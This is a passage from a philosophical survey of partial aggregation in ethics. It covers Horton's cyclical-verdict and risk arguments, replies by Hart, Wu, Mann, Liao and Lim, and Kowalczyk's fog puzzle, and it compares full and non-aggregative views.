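The appeal to dominance gives a partial aggregator a principled reason to find the first horn worse, but it does much less to make the second horn acceptable. By the partial aggregator's own standards, 4,000 fingers outweigh twenty arms. So in Case 9, the group that was already winning gains the weightier addition and loses as a result. The stronger individual claims in the other addition do not explain this, because those claims lose when the two additions are compared alone.

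### Four options, not two

Horton uses the buttons to argue that, on a view that accepts the second horn, the length of a rescuer's arms could affect whom they may save. Hart replies that the example doesn't reproduce Case 9, because the choice on one side doesn't limit the choice on the other. The rescuer therefore has four options (C and E, C and F, D and E, and D and F), whereas Case 9 has only two.

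To reproduce Case 9, Hart supposes that D and E share a wire, as do C and F, so that pressing either button in a pair disables the other. The rescuer then faces one decision between two combinations, even if they have to press the buttons one after the other. With Horton's original wiring, the rescuer faces two decisions even if they can reach all the buttons at once, and they should press D and F.

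This is a good answer to the example, but independent buttons create another problem for a view that accepts the second horn. Compare three of the options, two at a time:

- **C and E with D and F.** This is Case 9, so C and E are at least as choiceworthy.
- **D and F with D and E.** The people in D keep their arms either way, and the person in C dies either way. The choice is between 4,000 fingers and twenty arms, so D and F win.
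- **D and E with C and E.** The people in E keep their arms either way, and the people in F lose their fingers either way. The choice is between twenty arms and one death, so D and E win.

The result is a cycle in which D and F beat D and E, D and E beat C and E, and C and E are at least as choiceworthy as D and F.

If C and E are merely permissible in Case 9, nothing beats D and F, so the rescuer can press those buttons. But Match by Closeness and Strongest Decides both require the rescuer to choose C and E there. The remaining option, C and F, loses to D and F because twenty arms outweigh one death. So on these views, each of the four options loses to another.

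Under Hart's advice to treat independent choices separately, the rescuer should still press D and F. The problem is that whether the rescuer should save the dying person now depends on which other combinations are available. If the rescuer could also save C and F, or D and E, they should let the person in C die. Without those two options, they should save that person, even though they would not have chosen either of them.

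This reply has some merit. With independent buttons, the rescuer can save both the dying person and the 4,000 fingers, so only the people in D compete with the dying person, and their claims are relevant to a death. With the shared wires, saving the fingers means letting that person die. The wiring therefore changes who competes with whom, while an extra inch of reach does not. But a partial aggregator who gives this answer must again hold that options the rescuer will not take can change what the rescuer ought to do, as in the older choice among a death, twenty arms and 4,000 fingers. Someone who could accept that in the older case can probably accept it here. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu goes further and rejects several principles about sequences of choices.

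### Redrawing partial aggregation

Other philosophers have revised the view itself. According to van Gils, Tadros refined Local Relevance in response to Horton before publishing it in 2019. Van Gils nevertheless thinks it fails in the case where a million people join one side and twenty join the other.

Mann's *The Relevance View* (2020) defends what Tomlin called Anchor by Competition, on which a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest opposing claim. She suggests that her reply to Tomlin also works against Horton, who in her view relies on a similar dominance principle. Anchor by Competition favors C and E in Case 9, so it conflicts with Weak Additivity. It also conflicts with the equal-additions premise, because the reversal in Tomlin's case of the billion fingers still occurs if only 4,000 fingers are added to each side.

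Rüger (2020), in *Aggregation with Constraints*, proposes a more modest view, on which very strong individual claims sometimes rule out bringing about the best outcome. He connects Horton's argument with separability, the idea that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. John Broome proved that an ordering of outcomes by value satisfies a strong form of separability if and only if it is additive. The proof does not apply directly to partial aggregation, because "ought to be chosen over" is not transitive on such views and so does not yield an ordering. But it suggests that Horton's principles are close to full aggregation. Like partial aggregators, egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself reject separability.

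In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) derives a partially aggregative view from the idea that actions must be justifiable to each person individually, and develops it for structurally complex cases. If the view's defenders accept Horton's three verdicts about deaths, arms and fingers, they too must reject Weak Additivity or the equal-additions premise.

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, avoid the conflict by rejecting one of those verdicts. They determine a claim's relevance by a threshold, based on what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, rather than by how close the claim is to a competing one. Claims above the threshold all count against one another, and claims below it never count against claims above it.

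Death, a lost arm and a lost finger all fall above the threshold, so enough lost fingers outweigh a death, and we must reject the verdict that one death outweighs 4,000 lost fingers. If we replace the finger with a harm below the threshold, such as liver spots, we must instead reject the verdict that enough of the lesser harm outweighs twenty lost arms. In both cases, Horton's three verdicts no longer form a cycle.

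This again divides harms into serious and trivial, and it has the same difficulty with harms that differ only slightly. Treating the threshold as vague might make the jump between neighboring harms less sharp but would not remove it. Liao and Lim also prefer a version on which the rescuer may satisfy either set of claims when all of them fall below the threshold. On that version, a rescuer may cure one person's liver spots rather than a million other people's.

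## Risk, repeated choices, and always or never aggregating, 2020 to 2026

In the cases so far, every rescuer knows exactly whom each choice would save. Real helpers rarely know this, and most of us think they may take a tiny risk with someone's life for a small benefit. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses cases of risk to make a second argument against partial aggregation and concludes that full aggregation is the only plausible response.

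### Tiny risks, taken many times

Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013) contains a forerunner of the argument. Someone has swallowed poison that will give them a headache and then kill them, and you can bring one of two antidotes. The first is certain to save their life but does nothing for the headache. The second would also cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing at all. If you may drive a friend to the airport to spare them the subway, despite the small risk of a fatal crash, you may presumably bring the second antidote.

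Suppose you face this choice repeatedly, with a new victim each time. If you always bring the risky antidote, and the series is long enough, about one person in every billion will almost certainly die, and the rest will have their headaches cured. So a series of permissible acts seems to amount to curing 999,999,999 headaches rather than saving a life.

Derek Parfit thought we should not ignore a very small chance if we will take it very many times. Dougherty replies that this overlooks the independence of the risks. Whether you may leave home on Tuesday without checking the gas depends on Tuesday's risk, not on how often you have skipped the check before. Dougherty does not say which judgment we should give up. One option is to permit the chancy antidote because it is in each victim's interest at the time you bring it. That defense is unavailable in Horton's cases because the people at risk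 are not the people who benefit.

Wu restates the cases without a villain who appears in Horton's originals, and uses "a zillion" for some enormous number.

- **One headache.** If you snap your fingers, you cure someone's headache, but there is a one-in-a-zillion chance that another person will die.
- **A zillion headaches.** If you snap your fingers, you cure a zillion people's headaches, but one random member of another zillion people will die.
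- **The corridor.** You must walk past a zillion pairs of rooms. In each pair, the person on the left has a headache. Pressing a button cures it and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. After your walk comes a random draw, and anyone holding the winning ticket dies.

A partial aggregator says that you should snap to cure one headache but must not snap to cure a zillion. Pressing any one button in the corridor seems just like snapping to cure one headache. But if you press them all, you hand out every ticket, so one person is certain to die and a zillion headaches disappear, which is also the result of snapping to cure a zillion headaches. Because the death is certain, Horton does not need Dougherty's further premise that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is wrong to make that outcome nearly certain.

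Wu identifies three principles that connect the cases:

1. **Moral Equivalence.** If you may snap to cure one headache, you may press each button, since the two acts are alike in the ways that matter.
2. **Individual Choices to Sequences.** If you may make each choice in a series, you may make the whole series of choices.
3. **Sequences to Outcomes.** If you may make one series of choices rather than another, you may also choose its outcome over the other's when a single choice offers both.

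Together, the argument's premises imply that you may snap to cure a zillion headaches. Horton also gives two variants of the argument, both starting from the claim that you must snap to cure one headache. In one he concludes that you must also snap to cure a zillion, and in the other only that you may.

### The same conflict without risk

Wu shows that revising some verdict about risk would not help a partial aggregator, using the case of a rescuer who knows on Monday that she will face three choices. Twenty lost arms again outweigh a death, but here twenty lost fingers are enough to outweigh a lost arm.

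| Day | One island | Other island | Partial aggregator saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A: 2 deaths | D: 40 arms | D |
| Tuesday | B: 80 arms | E: 1,600 fingers | E |
| Wednesday | C: 3,200 fingers | F: 1 death | F |

By Wednesday evening the rescuer has prevented one death, forty lost arms and 1,600 lost fingers. Going to the other three islands would have prevented twice as many of each. In a single choice between the two outcomes, any plausible view favors preventing more harm, yet the three principles imply that the rescuer is permitted to prevent less. A partial aggregator must therefore reject at least one of the principles, whatever they think about risk. They must also reject Weak Additivity, as Hart and Steuwer already do.

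Wu's first argument against the principles is that they conflict with other common judgments. Suppose you prefer neither coffee nor tea, and adding a dollar to either would not make you prefer it. Philosophers call such options "on a par". On Monday you can have coffee with a dollar or plain tea, and on Tuesday tea with a dollar or plain coffee. You may choose the tea on Monday and the coffee on Tuesday. But then you have one of each drink and no money, when you could have had the same drinks and two dollars.

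The variant that moves from requirements to requirements conflicts with personal prerogatives, which limit what morality can demand of us. Wu thinks you must suffer one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but may refuse to suffer for decades, no matter how many people that would spare an hour. The example needs far more repetitions than Wu gives it, because 20,000 seconds is only five and a half hours. Five and a half decades of pain would take over a billion choices and spare more than a hundred billion people, and someone drawn to full aggregation may doubt that you could refuse that.

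The remaining variant conflicts with cyclical preferences, which Wu illustrates with a case from Warren Quinn. A machine gives you electric shocks at levels from 0 to 1,000, and you barely notice the difference between one level and the next. You get $10,000 for each step up. Every step seems worth taking, but you should not accept excruciating shocks for $10 million.

Only Quinn's example closely resembles the partial aggregator's problem. The coffee drinker may end up without the two dollars but can easily avoid this, whereas the daily verdicts about the islands require the rescuer to bring about an outcome that would be wrong to choose directly. Wu grants that cyclical preferences are much more controversial than partial aggregation. So a critic could accept parity and prerogatives, reject cyclical preferences, and keep only the principle that if each step is required, the outcome is at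 least permissible. Wu calls this selectiveness ad hoc, but the principle follows from either of the other variants, so the critic is only assuming less than someone who accepts one of those.

Wu's second argument, which is better, distinguishes two ways to decide over time. On the Immediate Perspective, we consider only what the present choice will affect, including which options it leaves for later. On the Planning Perspective, we compare the outcomes of every available series of choices and aim for one of the best. Moral Equivalence fits the Immediate Perspective, and Sequences to Outcomes fits the Planning Perspective. To accept all three principles, we must suppose that both perspectives govern the same choice. Both perspectives lead to the same acts in ordinary cases, where "ought to be chosen over" is transitive, which would explain why both seem right.

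From the Immediate Perspective, the rescuer should save D, E and F, because nothing they do on Monday affects anyone on the islands they will reach later. From the Planning Perspective, Wu thinks, the rescuer should save A, B and C. Horton objects to both. It would be strange if the rescuer had to save A, B and C when they could save all three at once on Monday, but had to save D, E and F when they must choose day by day. And if the rescuer has a weak heart and might die after Monday, it would be strange if Monday's choice depended on whether they will live until Wednesday.

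Wu replies that the objection to each perspective relies on the other, so a partial aggregator should pick one perspective and discount the objection to it. This is consistent, but the Planning Perspective has another problem. The rescuer can bring about eight outcomes, not two. Saving A, B and F is better than saving A, B and C, because the only difference is one death against 3,200 fingers. Saving A, E and F is better than that, and saving D, E and F is better still, but saving D, E and F is worse than saving A, B and C. Each of the eight outcomes is worse than some other, so the rescuer has no best outcome to plan for.

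Wu's distinction answers part of Horton's arm-span example. Anyone who thinks an inch of reach cannot matter is assuming that only the final outcome counts, not the steps leading to it. A partial aggregator who takes the Immediate Perspective can reject that assumption and say that a rescuer who must press one button at a time should consider only the people each press affects. But a rescuer who can reach both pairs still has the four options Hart pointed out, and on some partial views each loses to another.

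### One choice in the fog

Wu's reply depends on the agent making several choices. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) describes a ship's captain who makes only one. The captain has medicine that people on three islands need. Without it, the one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Because of thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is in one of three equally likely positions. The ship can reach two islands from each position, but the people on the farther one would have a stressful wait.

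| Chance | Closer island | More remote island | Partial aggregator saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A | B | B |
| 1/3 | B | C | C |
| 1/3 | C | A | A |

Wherever the ship is, a partial aggregator should prefer the more remote island. The principle of Statewise Dominance is that if you should take one option however your uncertainty turns out, you should take it now. So the captain should head for the more remote island.

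From each islander's point of view, the chance of rescue is one in three either way, but if the captain heads for the closer island, a rescued islander does not have to wait. So heading for the closer island gives everyone better prospects. By the principle of Ex-Ante Pareto, the captain should not choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects.

Horton's and Dougherty's cases assume that a rational person would accept a small risk of something terrible in return for a likely benefit. Kowalczyk's puzzle does not need this assumption, since even someone who refused all such gambles would prefer a better rescue to a worse one if the chance of each were the same. The puzzle also poses no problem for full aggregation or non-aggregation, because neither view favors the more remote island in all three positions.

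On an ex-post view, the captain works out which harms are relevant in each possible position and averages over the positions. This favors the more remote island, although the islanders would unanimously vote to replace the captain. On an ex-ante view, the captain compares what each person can expect to lose and heads for the closer island. But this captain knows they would have to turn around if the fog lifted, whatever it revealed. Kowalczyk expects some readers to conclude that partial aggregation is false and others to give up one of the two principles.

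The ex-ante view also avoids the problem in Horton's corridor case, but it implies that you should snap to cure a zillion headaches even though someone is certain to die. This is because each person on the right loses only a zillionth of a life in expectation, which is a smaller loss than a headache.

### Always or never

The PhilEvents program for *Partial Aggregation*, a workshop held in Manchester in September 2025, lists as an open question whether partial aggregation collapses into full aggregation or into scepticism about aggregation. Horton argues for full aggregation by elimination. He argued in 2018 and 2020 that no partial view is acceptable, and his 2021 survey, "Partial aggregation in ethics", reviews the most influential partial views and their main problems.

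Ruling out partial aggregation does not by itself show whether we should always or never aggregate. Neither the 2018 dilemma nor Wu's islands counts against non-aggregation. The corridor does, because a non-aggregator can also believe that you should risk a life to cure one headache but must not let someone die to cure a zillion headaches. Horton's second argument therefore supports "always" over "never", which his first cannot do. The support is limited, since a non-aggregator can use Wu's reply too.

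The drawback of full aggregation is that it implies enough headaches outweigh a death, which few respondents in Voorhoeve's survey accepted. Its defenders can reply that nobody can intuitively grasp numbers that large. They need not be utilitarians, since, as van Gils points out, prioritarians also aggregate fully. Prioritarians hold that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. They give the dying person's claim extra weight before adding up the claims, so it takes more headaches to outweigh the death, but enough headaches still do.

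Philosophers still rely on scepticism about aggregation. Curran (2025), for example, relies on it in *Longtermism and aggregation* to argue that future people have only extremely weak claims to most interventions meant to benefit the far future, however many people there will be.

Wu has since argued that we should never aggregate. In a recent draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu asks how much it would matter if a show started a few minutes late for a googol people (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Wu argues that the answer doesn't depend on the alternatives, because a leaking sink matters more than a wobbly table however much either would cost to fix. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we should not rely on them to conclude that the show should be delayed for a stagehand who has collapsed. If it matters little, harms to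 different people presumably never add up.

Wu admits that this argument is quick. A partial aggregator can say that the delay is enormously bad but the stagehand still has the stronger claim to our help. Being wrong about how bad something is does not obviously make us wrong about whom to help.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* compares moral importance to curiosity, which can be much greater in one person than in another but does not add up across people. On this view, a rescuer must justify a choice to each person who loses by pointing to what someone else had at stake, and cannot use the same person to justify it to two people. The rescuer should choose so that the strongest remaining complaint is as weak as possible.

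Suppose you can give Alice $1,000, or give Bob and Carol $900 each. If you help Alice, her interest can offset Bob's complaint or Carol's but not both, so the other still has a complaint worth $900. If you help Bob and Carol, Bob's interest offsets most of Alice's complaint. So you should help Bob and Carol, even though you never add their interests together. You should still help the stagehand rather than any number of spectators, because a spectator's interest offsets almost none of the stagehand's complaint.

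Horton's 2018 argument still applies to this theory. In an example that shows why, death has a strength of 20, a lost arm 12 and a lost finger 7, and a remaining complaint is the difference between two strengths.

| Choice | Strongest complaint after saving the first group | Strongest complaint after saving the second group | Save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 2 arms | 12 | 8 | arms |
| 2 arms or 3 fingers | 7 | 5 | fingers |
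| 1 death or 3 fingers | 7 | 13 | death |
| 1 death and 2 arms, or 2 arms and 3 fingers | 7 | 8 | death and arms |

The top three verdicts form the familiar cycle, and the last violates Weak Additivity. The theory also has an odd implication about numbers. Given these strengths, two lost arms outweigh a death, but if a lost arm were less than half as bad as death, even a billion lost arms would not outweigh one death.

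Someone can reject summing claims and still let several weaker claims defeat a stronger one, which is enough for Horton's argument to apply. To avoid the argument by never aggregating, one must hold that no number of weaker claims can defeat a stronger one. A rescuer would then have to let a million people become paralyzed to save one life.
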